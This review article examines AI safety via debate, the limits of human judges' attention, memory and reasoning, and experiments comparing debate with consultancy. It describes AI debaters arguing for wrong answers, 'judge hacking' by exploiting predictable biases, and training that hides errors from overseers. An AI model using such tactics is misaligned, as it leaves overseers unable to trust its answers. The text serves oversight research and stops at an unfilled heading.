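# Human judges of AI arguments: how limited attention and reasoning affect the quality of oversight

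## How a person judges between two AI arguments, and why the judge matters

In AI safety, debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge decides which answer to believe. Here, "judge" means a person, and "model judge" means an AI system in the same role. Debate is one form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor could not do or fully check alone.

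The need for such methods comes from how developers train AI systems. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what a person can contribute to the training. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, and the system learns by imitation. A person cannot perform other tasks but can still recognise a good performance, and the paper's example is a robot doing a backflip. In the hard cases, a person cannot tell whether an answer is right even after looking at it. Someone with no medical training who asks an AI system whether two drugs are safe together might receive a fluent page of pharmacology with one wrong sentence, and could only guess whether to approve it.

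### The debate proposal

Irving and colleagues proposed adding a second system whose reward depends on finding the wrong sentence. Both systems receive the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one system's win is the other's loss, and the developer trains both to win as often as they can. Everything depends on what the authors labelled their central claim: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, telling the truth is the best way to win, and the judge gets reliable answers to questions that they could not have settled alone. (In an idealised version, with perfect players and a simple algorithm as judge, the authors proved that debate can settle a class of problems believed to be far larger than the class the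 judge could settle by checking single answers.)

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge might prefer Bali because it is warmer, but the Alaska side points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The Bali side answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this one line of argument, not a full comparison of climates, prices and flights, so it is good evidence only if both systems chose their strongest reply at every step.

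The experimental support in 2018 was slight. Two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing it one pixel at a time to an image classifier that acted as judge. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it was given six random pixels. When the debaters picked the six pixels, the honest side won on 88.9% of the images. The debaters could not falsify a pixel and the judge was software, so the result is weak evidence of how well people would judge.

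In that experiment the researchers assigned the sides, which is necessary for scoring a judge. The honest debater defends the correct answer, and the dishonest debater defends the wrong one. In the original game the systems choose their own answers, so both may choose the same one, and neither has to lie.

The digit experiment also shows a substitution that recurs in later research. Irving and colleagues wanted a method for a capability gap, where the debaters reason better or know more than the judge even when all of them see the same evidence. They had no such systems to test, so they created an information gap, in which the debaters can see evidence, such as an image or a source text, that the judge cannot. In their words, they replaced "thinks better" with "knows more". The two gaps may behave quite differently, because a debater can close an information gap by showing the judge the right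 passage, but a judge facing a capability gap may not follow the reasoning even with every passage available.

Researchers usually test whether the second debater helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system, the consultant, argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge may question it. If the consultant defends the wrong answer in half the cases, a judge who always accepts its answer will be right half the time.

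### What the judge has to do

In an invented example, two AIs debate the year in which a dam first generated power at full capacity. They can read the company's archive, but the judge sees only the passages they quote, which software confirms are genuine. One debater answers 1962 and quotes an annual report stating that all four turbines entered service that November. The other answers 1964 and quotes a 1963 letter in which an engineer wrote that the turbines were running at two-thirds load until crews finished repairing a tunnel. The 1962 debater replies that the letter concerns only one turbine. The 1964 debater quotes the letter's next line, which mentions "all units", and adds a record that the repair ended in March 1964. Finally, the 1962 debater points out that the annual report describes the dam as "fully operational". The judge decides for 1964, with 85% confidence.

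To get there, the judge performed six tasks:

1. Read the question, the two answers and every statement. A judge who misses the words "at full capacity" will find for 1962 and feel sure of it.
2. Hold both cases in mind. By the end this means two dates, a load figure, a tunnel, a disputed turbine and a note of which side said what. All of it competes for working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold and manipulate at one moment. The demand that a task makes on working memory is its cognitive load.
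3. Check claims. The software vouches for the quotations but not for the 1962 debater's reading of the letter, which the judge has to compare with the letter's next line.
4. Weigh what survives the check, here a general phrase in an annual report against a specific load figure from an engineer.
5. Decide when to stop. After the opening statement 1962 looked settled.
6. State a verdict and a confidence.

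Irving and colleagues advised against ending a debate when the judge feels ready to decide. In the holiday example, the judge feels ready to choose Bali before hearing about the passport, and may feel ready to choose Alaska straight afterwards. They would let the debate run until one side expects no further statement to change the judge's mind. They also suggested testing the debate by asking for the judge's opinion at several points. If each new statement still changes that opinion at the end, the debate is not working. A judge with many more cases to get through will be tempted to stop sooner.

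Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, tested the judge's role informally with colleagues. In an early trial, on a question in theoretical computer science, the layperson judging misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The honest debater could not tell what the judge was thinking, and so never corrected an easy mistake. In a later debate, capped at 3,000 words, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them picked the honest side. They were asked to take no more than 15 to 20 minutes and to report their confidence before and after reading, which separates the effect of the debate from what they already believed. Irving and Askell did not offer either trial as data, but anyone organising such judgements should expect misunderstandings like the one in the first.

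Two measures describe how well a judge performs. Judge accuracy is the share of cases in which the judge picks the correct answer. When there are two possible answers, random guessing gives 50% accuracy on average. Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches their accuracy. When a well-calibrated judge reports 80% confidence, the verdict is right 80% of the time. Suppose two judges each decide 100 debates and get 70 right. One reports 95% confidence every time. The other reports 90% confidence in 40 cases, of which 36 are right, and 57% in the remaining 60, of which 34 are right. Only the second judge is well calibrated, so an overseer can use that judge's confidence to identify the 60 cases that most need review.

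### Two uses of a verdict

Irving and colleagues intended the verdict as a training signal that rewards the winning debater. After training, the system can simply answer questions without needing a debate. Because human time is expensive, they also expected another model to learn to predict the judges' verdicts and decide most of the training debates in their place. A judge's habits would then affect far more cases than the judge had read.

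When verdicts are used to train debaters, the pattern of the judges' errors matters most. Suppose judges are wrong in one debate out of ten. If their mistakes are random, they add noise that averages out over more verdicts. But if the mistakes all come from a tendency to believe whoever cites a precise figure, training rewards precise figures, debaters produce more of them, and the judges are soon wrong more often. This is a systematic error, which adding judges does not cancel because they all tend to err in the same direction. Winning by exploiting such predictable errors, instead of by being right, is called judge hacking.

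Several papers from 2026 raise this worry about human feedback in general. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, write that the limits of human cognition under time pressure contribute to errors that training then builds into the system. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that optimising AI research for human approval concentrates its remaining errors where people fail to notice them. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that when raters' own judgement has deteriorated, training on their approval would favour systems that keep oversight ineffective. As a safeguard, it proposes auditing approval against an independent measure of how good the oversight is.

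A verdict can also serve as a one-off decision, such as whether to accept a piece of code or act on a medical summary. An error then affects only that case, because no system is trained on the verdict. It may still do serious harm, so the judge's stated confidence matters. Irving and Askell pointed out that when a decision might be catastrophic, people can usually delay and gather more information. If the judge is calibrated, a verdict given with 55% confidence is a reason to delay.

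### Questions that a machine can settle

Some answers need no human judge. The clearest cases are formal proofs, which *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines as proofs checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Software generally does the checking, and Lean is widely used for it.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026), the written draft ran to 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to publish it. No referee could have judged the result by reading. Alpöge instead published 17 million lines of Lean code, and the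 Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They established that the formal statement of the hypothesis is correct, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors.

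People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and zero cubed plus zero cubed equals zero cubed. The post also examines a batch of mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who assumed that the code proved the main theorem would have been wrong about roughly one result in eight.

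Most questions have no formal statement. Bowkis and colleagues use the term "fuzzy tasks" for work without clear evaluation criteria, where human judgement is systematically flawed, and they include much of AI safety research in this category. A proof checker can't determine whether a set of test results shows that a new AI model is safe to release, so someone has to weigh the evidence.

### The untested claim about people

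Irving and Askell pointed out that debaters try only to win, and that only the judge's verdict gives them a reason to be truthful. Training could therefore produce two superb debaters and still yield false answers if falsehoods convince the judge. So the hypothesis that good play leads to true answers is partly a claim about human psychology, and in 2019 nobody had tested it.

Irving and Askell described debate as an amplifier. A judge who gives up biases once somebody points them out could reach better verdicts with debate than alone, because an honest debater will point them out. But a judge who enjoys having those biases confirmed will reward the debater who confirms them, and could end up further from the truth than without any debate. Irving and Askell inferred that debate may work above some threshold of judge ability and fail below it, and they did not know which side people fall on.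 They called the threshold an intuition and noted that it might differ widely between questions, or that the region between success and failure might be very broad.

Their solution was to run experiments with people in all three roles, since the AI systems of the time could not hold a debate in ordinary language. They wanted to know how well untrained people judge, whether one can tell good judges from bad, and whether skill on one subject carries over to another. They also asked whether it would help to train judges, use group verdicts, restrict what debaters may say, or avoid the kinds of question that people answer badly.

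Today's AI systems can debate in ordinary language, but two difficulties that Irving and Askell foresaw remain. The first is that debate is meant for questions with no other source of truth, but experimenters need to know the right answer to score the judge. They therefore use questions whose answers are hidden only from the judge, and must infer whether the results carry over to harder questions. The second is finding people who lie well. A reluctant or clumsy liar makes the judge look better than they are, which could make a method that doesn't work appear to work, the error Irving and Askell feared most.

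*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) that Irving co-wrote, extends the argument from debate to the whole of training. People select the data, state the preferences that a model learns from, audit the finished system and oversee it at work, and the authors consider these judgements "strikingly under-examined". They name five bottlenecks: biased and context-sensitive judgement, contested values, limited attention and throughput, limited counterfactual reasoning, and expertise-limited verification. For the judge of a debate, limited attention most directly affects reading and holding two cases in mind, while limited expertise most directly affects checking claims.

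AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda turns the worry into research problems. It assumes that a model's output has a true quality even if nobody can see it immediately, that the model has more knowledge than the people rating it, and that their ratings shape the model. The task is to design a procedure that still produces good outputs under these conditions. Open questions include whether to give more weight to confident ratings, whether extra time to reflect is worth having fewer ratings, and whether people can tell which is right when one copy of a strong model criticises another, the question that debate began with.

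The institute's alignment team no longer relies on judges being above a threshold. In its 2025 research agenda, UK AISI accepted that judges may be systematically wrong on particular topics, or that debaters may find reliable ways to manipulate them. A team member explained the alternative in the discussion below the agenda. The designer assumes that people are wrong on some unknown fraction of questions, and looks for a form of debate that reports uncertainty instead of a verdict when errors of that size could reverse the final answer. The agenda lists such a protocol as an open problem, and the team member conceded that even this approach needs a big assumption about people.

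## How much a person can read, hold in mind and check

Psychologists have measured how well people read, remember and check arguments, mostly in experiments unrelated to AI. Their results give rough limits on how much an overseer can ask one judge to do in one sitting.

### Reading speed

The broadest estimate of reading speed comes from *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), a meta-analysis of 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults reading English non-fiction silently average 238 words per minute, and most fall between 175 and 300. Textbooks often give 300 as the normal rate. Brysbaert traces that figure partly to tests that used very easy texts and partly to an often-repeated table of reading speeds from ten fast readers, who were probably students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

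Much of the limit on reading speed comes from the eyes. They take in text only while they are still, and they stop four or five times a second. At each stop a reader sees seven or eight letters clearly. At four stops a second and seven letters a stop, a person reads 1,680 letters a minute, or about 280 words. Anyone who reads more than 1,000 words a minute, as some courses promise to teach, therefore loses much of the meaning. Smaller gains are possible, since rewards led people in two experiments from the 1970s to read faster with little loss of comprehension.

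Brysbaert's estimate of 238 words a minute is probably too high for a judge. It draws on studies of reading for comprehension or pleasure and leaves out studying for facts, which is closer to a judge's work. The reading researcher Ronald Carver estimated that people slow to 200 words a minute when they expect a multiple-choice test, and to 138 when they have to recall the text from memory. Even 200 may be too high, because Carver also put normal reading at 300, which Brysbaert's data show to be too fast.

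Most of the participants were university students. In one study that also tested people from outside the university, the students read 248 words a minute and the others 218. Older adults and people reading in a second language are slower. In a Dutch-language sample, the more conscientious students tended to read more slowly, so an organiser who picks the fastest readers may end up with less conscientious judges. Results also vary widely between studies, from about 100 words a minute to more than 380. Instead of relying on the average, an organiser can time a few judges on a real transcript.

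Listening to a debate instead of reading it saves no time. Audiobooks run at 140 to 180 words a minute. Listeners can follow speech at up to about 275 words a minute, but *A Lingering Question Addressed*, which compared reading with listening, found that the most efficient listening rate is very close to the rate at which people read.

### Holding two cases in mind

After reading an argument, a judge still has to hold the important parts in mind. The best-known estimate of how much people can hold is seven items, from George Miller in 1956. According to Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Miller meant seven as a rough guide and a rhetorical device, and the real limit is three to five chunks. A chunk is a group of items that a person treats as one unit. The digits 911007101123 are twelve items to most people, but four chunks to someone who recognises 911, 007, 101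 and 123. Cowan's later article *The Magical Mystery Four* gives the same range, three to five meaningful items, for young adults.

How many items a person can hold in mind depends on the material and on what else the person is doing. People can repeat back around eight digits or six concrete words, as *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* reports, but they can hold only one or two shaded cubes. They remember digits and words partly by silently repeating them. When experimenters prevented this, people recalled about three chunks however long the list was, according to *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*. A judge can hardly rehearse one statement while reading the next, so three may be the more realistic figure. Psychologists broadly agree that the capacity is small, but they still disagree about what the limited resource is and how to measure it, as *Modelling Working Memory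 Capacity* describes.

A newcomer judging the dam debate had six items to track by the end. An engineer might combine the load figure, the tunnel and the turbine into a single idea, that the plant is running below capacity during repairs, and still be able to hold more in mind. Expertise therefore helps a judge keep track of the debate even when it doesn't supply the answer.

In memory experiments, participants can no longer see the material when they answer questions about it, but a judge can scroll back through the transcript. The judge therefore doesn't have to memorize it, and the limit applies only to how much they can bring together at one moment.

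### Points that depend on one another

In *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) proposed measuring this second limit by the number of variables a person has to relate in a single step. For example, a judge may have to decide whether two drugs are safe together. If one drug raises the risk of bleeding, and raises it more when the patient also takes the other, there are two variables. If the extra risk is larger in patients with weak kidneys, there are three. If the effect of weak kidneys on that extra risk is larger at high doses, there are four, and the judge has to consider all four together to get the right answer.

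Halford and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, showed 30 academics and graduate students bar charts of invented data on everyday topics, such as how much people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones and whether the preference is stronger for chocolate cake than for carrot cake. Participants had to complete a written description so that it matched the chart. To make sure that any difficulty came from the relations between the variables and not from the amount of reading, the researchers compared, for example, one three-variable problem with a pair of two-variable problems that together had as many bars and about as much text.

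The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) describes a study in which 30 people worked on puzzles with different numbers of variables. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three variables and four, and at five, participants did no better than chance. Forgetting the data can't explain the failure, because the charts were in front of them. One person working on four variables said, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". A study this small, with one kind of puzzle, is weak evidence for a limit of exactly four. But all the participants had experience with this type of data, and an untrained judge is unlikely to do better.

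The participants' confidence fell along with their accuracy, which is reassuring because judges who know they are confused can say so. Halford warned of a worse outcome, in which an overloaded person switches to a simplified version of the task and gets it wrong. A judge who leaves kidney function out of the drug question can still give a firm verdict, and a reviewer cannot see the omission from the verdict alone. Asking judges to write down which facts decided the case, and how those facts affect one another, would give the reviewer some chance of noticing it.

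The limit doesn't apply to every long list of considerations. If age, dose and kidney function each add a fixed amount of risk, the judge can deal with them one at a time and keep a running total. Halford's task was designed to stop people from splitting up the problem this way.

### Reasoning with a second task or a deadline

Psychologists who study how mental load affects reasoning often use syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. A syllogism is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. For example, "All mammals can walk; whales are mammals; therefore, whales can walk" is valid, even though its first premise and conclusion are false. Many people call such an argument invalid because of belief bias, the tendency to judge reasoning by whether its conclusion sounds true.

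In *Dual Processing in Reasoning* (2006), De Neys gave eight syllogisms to 308 first-year psychology students in Belgium. Belief and logic conflicted in four of them, as in the whale example, and led to the same answer in the other four. Before each problem, one group saw four scattered dots in a three-by-three grid for less than a second, and had to reproduce the pattern after answering. Holding the pattern in mind used up part of their working memory. A second group had an easy pattern of three dots in a row, and a third had no pattern to remember.

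Having to remember the scattered dots did not affect students' scores when belief and logic agreed, but lowered them when the two conflicted. De Neys had also measured every student's working memory. On the conflict problems, the third of students with the largest working memory scored 13% lower than students who had no dots to remember, the middle third 16% lower and the bottom third 22% lower. The differences between these groups could be due to chance, but scores fell in all three, so choosing able judges would not remove the problem.

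Load impaired reasoning only where belief and logic conflicted, so its effect is easy to miss. Suppose an organiser tests an interface that shows the judge a timer, a chat window and two columns of argument. If most of the correct answers in the trial sound plausible, judges will score well even if the interface overloads them. To detect the overload, the trial needs questions whose correct answers sound wrong.

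The evidence on deadlines is less consistent. They usually make people less accurate, but they do not always increase belief bias. In one experiment, people given ten seconds for each syllogism showed substantially more belief bias and gave fewer logically correct answers than people without a limit. Evans, Handley and Bacon studied inferences from if-then statements about causes in *Reasoning under time pressure* (2009). Their participants drew fewer inferences from statements they disbelieved, whether or not the inferences were valid, but time pressure did not strengthen this bias. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* (2024) reports two experiments in which people inferred probabilities from causal relations less accurately when hurried.

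It is well established that conflict between belief and logic causes errors. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, found this again with 157 participants, who were slower and less accurate when the two disagreed. The explanation is disputed. According to Evans and Stanovich (2013), people give a default answer produced by fast, automatic processes unless they override it with slower reasoning, which depends heavily on working memory. This would explain De Neys's result.

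But people sometimes reach the logical answer at once. The psychologists Bence Bago and Wim De Neys found this even when they tried to prevent participants from reasoning slowly, and concluded that intuition can follow logic as well as belief. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, raises the possibility that some slow reasoning occurred anyway. But it rejects the idea that participants were merely guessing, because their first answers differed between problems where logic and belief conflicted and problems where they didn't. If Bago and De Neys are right, people can practise a check until it becomes automatic, and a trained judge might then keep making it under pressure.

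### False claims and time to reconsider

In a debate, unlike a syllogism, the judge must read claims that turn out to be false and then disregard them. In the early 1990s the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues argued that understanding a statement involves believing it at first, and that rejecting it takes further effort. In one of their experiments, people read crime reports in which false statements were printed in red, and then recommended a prison sentence. Some also had to watch for a particular digit on the screen. These distracted readers recommended sentences nearly twice as long when the false statements made the crime look worse as when they made it look milder. The false statements had little influence on readers without the extra task.

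Later work has weakened the general theory. Uri Hasson and colleagues showed in 2005 that interruption harmed people's memory of a statement's falsity only when the falsity told them nothing useful. You learn almost nothing about someone from hearing that they do not own a canoe, but if you hear that they did not vote, you know they stayed away from the polls. In a debate, a refuted claim is usually informative, because its failure supports the other side. A busy judge may therefore be less vulnerable than Gilbert's readers were, though a retraction late in a debate may not remove the effect of the original claim.

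Time to reconsider seems to help. In 2020, Bago, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook had 1,635 online participants judge the accuracy of political news headlines twice. Participants gave their first answer within a few seconds while remembering a dot pattern, and their second with no time limit or pattern to remember. The second time, they believed fewer false headlines and no fewer true ones, even when the headlines favoured their own party. They had no new evidence, so the improvement came from using what they already knew. A judge who knows nothing about the subject cannot gain in this way and needs the time to look things up in the transcript.

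### Why an overloaded judge relies on cues

People who lack the capacity to examine an argument can still judge it by simple cues, such as who is speaking. In the standard account, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, people respond to the quality of a message's arguments when they are both motivated and able to think about it, and rely on such cues when either condition is missing. A meta-analysis of 134 effects broadly supported this prediction, according to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*. Critics reply that the model is so flexible that it is hard to disprove, and that one process, rather than two, may handle both easy and hard information. The two views predict much the same behaviour from an overseer.

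Petty, Wells and Brock found in 1976 that distracting people made weak messages more persuasive and strong messages less so. Attentive people think of objections to a weak argument and supporting thoughts for a strong one, and distraction interrupts both. In a debate, distraction would narrow the honest debater's advantage. In a later experiment, giving distracted people more time to think about the message restored the influence of argument strength and reduced the influence of their mood.

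Chaiken (1980) pointed out that a cue can make people accept a conclusion without changing how well they take in the arguments. A judge might therefore summarise both cases correctly and still choose the one that looked more authoritative, and a comprehension quiz would not detect this.

Length is one such cue. In 1984 Petty and Cacioppo gave students either three or nine arguments for a new compulsory exam. Students whom the exam would never affect agreed more when given nine arguments than three, even if the arguments were weak. Those who might have to take it agreed more when given nine only if the arguments were good.

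The evidence for fluency, the feeling that something is easy to take in, is less direct. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, analysed 142 papers on a related effect. People who recall six occasions when they were assertive tend to rate themselves as more assertive than people who recall twelve, apparently because six come to mind more easily and people treat that ease as evidence of their assertiveness. But people produced these examples themselves, so the effect may not extend to how they judge a smoothly written argument.

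The evidence is clearest that judges rate an argument higher when they already agree with its claim. Wolfe and Kurby (2016) found this effect in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Deans-Browne and Singmann directly compared the effects of prior belief and argument quality. They asked people online to give their views on eight political claims and to rate a good or bad argument about each. The bad arguments had flaws such as circular reasoning or an appeal to popularity. Participants rated the good arguments higher, but in the first experiment agreement with the claim had about three times as large an effect as argument quality, according to Hedrih (2025) in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*. Asking for the ratings before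 the opinions made no difference.

Their third experiment included arguments with evidence on both sides. The left-wing and right-wing versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order but reached different conclusions. Participants preferred the version that matched their own politics. The effect is probably weaker for non-political questions, such as when a dam reached full power, because few judges have strong feelings about them.

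These errors are mostly systematic, but time pressure can also cause random ones. Jos Hornikx and colleagues found in 2021 that people's ratings of causal arguments under time pressure were unrelated to ratings made without it, or to whether people accepted the claims. An overseer can tell random errors from systematic ones by giving the same hurried cases to several judges. Averaging their verdicts will help if the judges disagree, but not if they agree on a wrong answer.

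Most individual cues have small effects. René Weber and Lucy Popova gathered 206 results from meta-analyses of persuasion and found a median correlation of 0.11, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Researchers chose the techniques in those studies, but a debater trained to win would keep whichever worked best on its judges, so the median is a poor guide to how much such a debater could gain.

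### Students, online workers and trained judges

Almost none of these participants resembled a trained judge. They were students earning course credit or online workers earning a small fee, and most spent seconds on each item. In one experiment, 249 UK residents rated 48 short arguments averaging 137 characters, a length that takes about six seconds to read. Nearly a quarter of the ratings came within one second. Excluding those ratings did not change the conclusions, but a careful judge should do better than a sample with so many rushed answers.

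The capacity limits probably apply to trained judges too. They were found in people who were trying to succeed, and they appeared in Halford's experienced academics and De Neys's most capable students. Familiarity with a subject lets a judge fit more information into each chunk, but there is no evidence here that training increases the number of chunks a judge can hold in mind.

The strength of the cue effects is much less certain. Pay, feedback and instructions to look for errors might all weaken them, while a debater practised at exploiting them might strengthen them. Debate also adds an opponent who can point out the trick, and the experiments don't show how a judge behaves when that happens. An organiser can use the psychology research to predict the direction of these effects, but has to measure their size with actual judges.

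### A reading budget

These reading speeds are reliable enough to plan with. At 238 words a minute, a judge with ten minutes can read about 2,400 words once, leaving no time to compare or check anything. A 600-word debate, with six turns of 100 words each, takes about two and a half minutes to read, or three minutes at Carver's 200 words a minute. The table shows how quickly the remaining time shrinks as a debate gets longer. It excludes the question and the two answers, which are usually short.

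| Debate | Words | One reading at 238 a minute | One reading at 200 a minute | Left from ten minutes, at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six turns of 100 words | 600 | 2.5 min | 3 min | 7 min |
| The same, with 600 words of quoted evidence | 1,200 | 5 min | 6 min | 4 min |
| Six turns of 300 words | 1,800 | 7.6 min | 9 min | 1 min |
| Six turns of 400 words | 2,400 | 10.1 min | 12 min | none |

Even in the shortest debate, comparing the two sides' statements can use up the seven minutes left after the first reading. Each side has made three statements, so there are nine ways to pair a statement from one side with one from the other. If the judge rereads both statements in every pair, that adds 1,800 words to the first reading, for a total of 2,400. At 238 words a minute, this takes the whole ten minutes and leaves no time to read the quoted evidence or think.

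A sensible judge would look for the one or two pairs that decide the matter rather than reread all nine, but may choose the wrong ones. In the dam debate, a judge who spent the time on the annual report instead of the engineer's letter would have got the answer wrong despite reading just as carefully.

The same arithmetic applies to Irving and Askell's informal trial, which had a cap of 3,000 words. Reading 3,000 words once takes nearly 13 minutes at 238 words a minute, and 15 minutes at 200. A judge who read at the slower speed and stopped after 15 minutes would have had no time to check anything or ask a question. Researchers who reuse that trial's limits should record how long each judge spends on the first reading, because a judge who spends nearly all the time on it is giving a verdict based on a first impression.

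## Deciding whether to show the judge two arguments, one or none

After working out how much a judge can read, an organiser has to decide what the judge should read. A judge can work from the question and the evidence alone, hear one AI system argue for an answer, or hear two systems argue for opposite answers. The second argument takes up the judge's time, and about half of every debate supports the wrong answer. Debate is worth having only if judges reach better verdicts with it than by spending the same time another way. Researchers have compared these options in experiments with people since 2022, and the results vary with the task, the debaters' skill and the alternative to which debate is compared.

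### Arguments beside a story the judge could skim

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave judges too little time to read a story and tested whether arguments about it would make up for that. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, they kept the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer. Fourteen freelance writers who had read the stories argued for one answer or the other in up to 500 characters and picked one to three short excerpts as support. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, so writers defending a wrong answer had a reason to mislead.

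The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with each story. They saw each story alone, with the supporting passages marked, or with both the marked passages and the arguments. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and the passages. Adding the arguments gave no clear benefit. In a survey afterwards, a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments, and those who reported reading them did no better than those who reported ignoring them.

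The 90-second limit gave workers little time to use the arguments. At their maximum lengths, two arguments and the usual four or five passages come to about 370 words. Reading them at 238 words a minute takes the full 90 seconds, which leaves no time to read the story. But time was not the only problem, because most workers answered before the limit, and accuracy was almost the same in pilot tests with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds.

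The two writers also worked alone, so neither answered the other's argument. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore hired ten more writers to rebut the existing arguments. They also tried out 32 freelancers as judges, kept the best 16, and allowed five minutes for each judgement. Judges who saw the story and the passages, without any arguments, were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time, and abstained otherwise. With the arguments and rebuttals they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. Differences of this size could be due to chance. When the researchers changed the rewards so that judges gained by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, the share of wrong answers was almost the same with arguments (13.3%) as without (13.7%).

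### Debates about a hidden story

In both experiments the judges could look at the story, so they did not depend much on the debaters. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judges saw only the arguments and the passages that debaters chose to quote, which software confirmed were genuine. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. Judges could ask questions after every round and decided when to stop. The debaters and judges were 19 people at New York University (NYU), 12 of them from its competitive debating team.

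The same people also judged consultancies, in which the consultant had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. A consultant could write twice as much per turn as a debater, so judges could receive the same amount of text per round in both formats. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two formats were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in 25. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

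The researchers scored each judge with the formula

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says 50% at once and stops scores −1. A confident mistake is expensive: giving the correct answer only a 5% chance costs 4.3 points. The average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. By this measure, judges gained something from a debate, but they would have done better to declare themselves undecided at the start than to question a consultant.

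Michael and colleagues also ran both formats with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in place of the human debaters. The difference between the formats disappeared, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. As a consultant assigned the wrong answer, it misled judges only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants. An opponent can add little when the judge already sees through a lone consultant. GPT-4 was also a poor opponent, and repeated itself so much that 35% of the text it quoted in debates had already appeared.

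The ten-point gap between human debate and human consultancy is weaker evidence than it looks, for several reasons. The researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy comparison only in June, and the participants changed in between. The same people judged many cases, and the researchers did not adjust their statistics for multiple comparisons. Two of the researchers judged 36 of the debates and got every one right. Without those 36, accuracy in debates would fall to about 79%, although excluding the consultancies these two judged would probably change accuracy in consultancies too.

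### AI debaters chosen for persuasiveness

A year later, AI debaters did produce the gap. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) kept the hidden stories and verified quotations but made the debaters more persuasive. Their debater, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model then picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Every debate and consultancy had three rounds and at most 900 words.

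The researchers recruited 30 people as judges and, after a test phase, kept 21, chosen for how much they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. These judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions and were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. They made fewer errors with debates both when they only read a finished transcript and when they could ask questions during the exchange, although the evidence was much stronger for finished transcripts. Letting judges ask questions did not make their verdicts on debates more accurate. This is convenient for an organiser, since many judges can read the same finished debate at different times.

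Khan and colleagues also asked people to choose between the answers without any help, and these people were right 60% of the time. That test used 24 questions and the main experiment used 47 different ones, so the increase from 60% to 88% is approximate. The 953 verdicts also contain less information than 953 independent verdicts would, because they came from 21 people and 47 stories. But across seven smaller trials of the set-up, accuracy in debates stayed between 86% and 92%, and it was higher than in consultancies in every trial that included both.

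People judged debates less accurately when the debaters were less persuasive. This fits the earlier result with GPT-4 and suggests that two weak debaters cannot replace two strong ones. In most of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly.

### An attempt with programming questions

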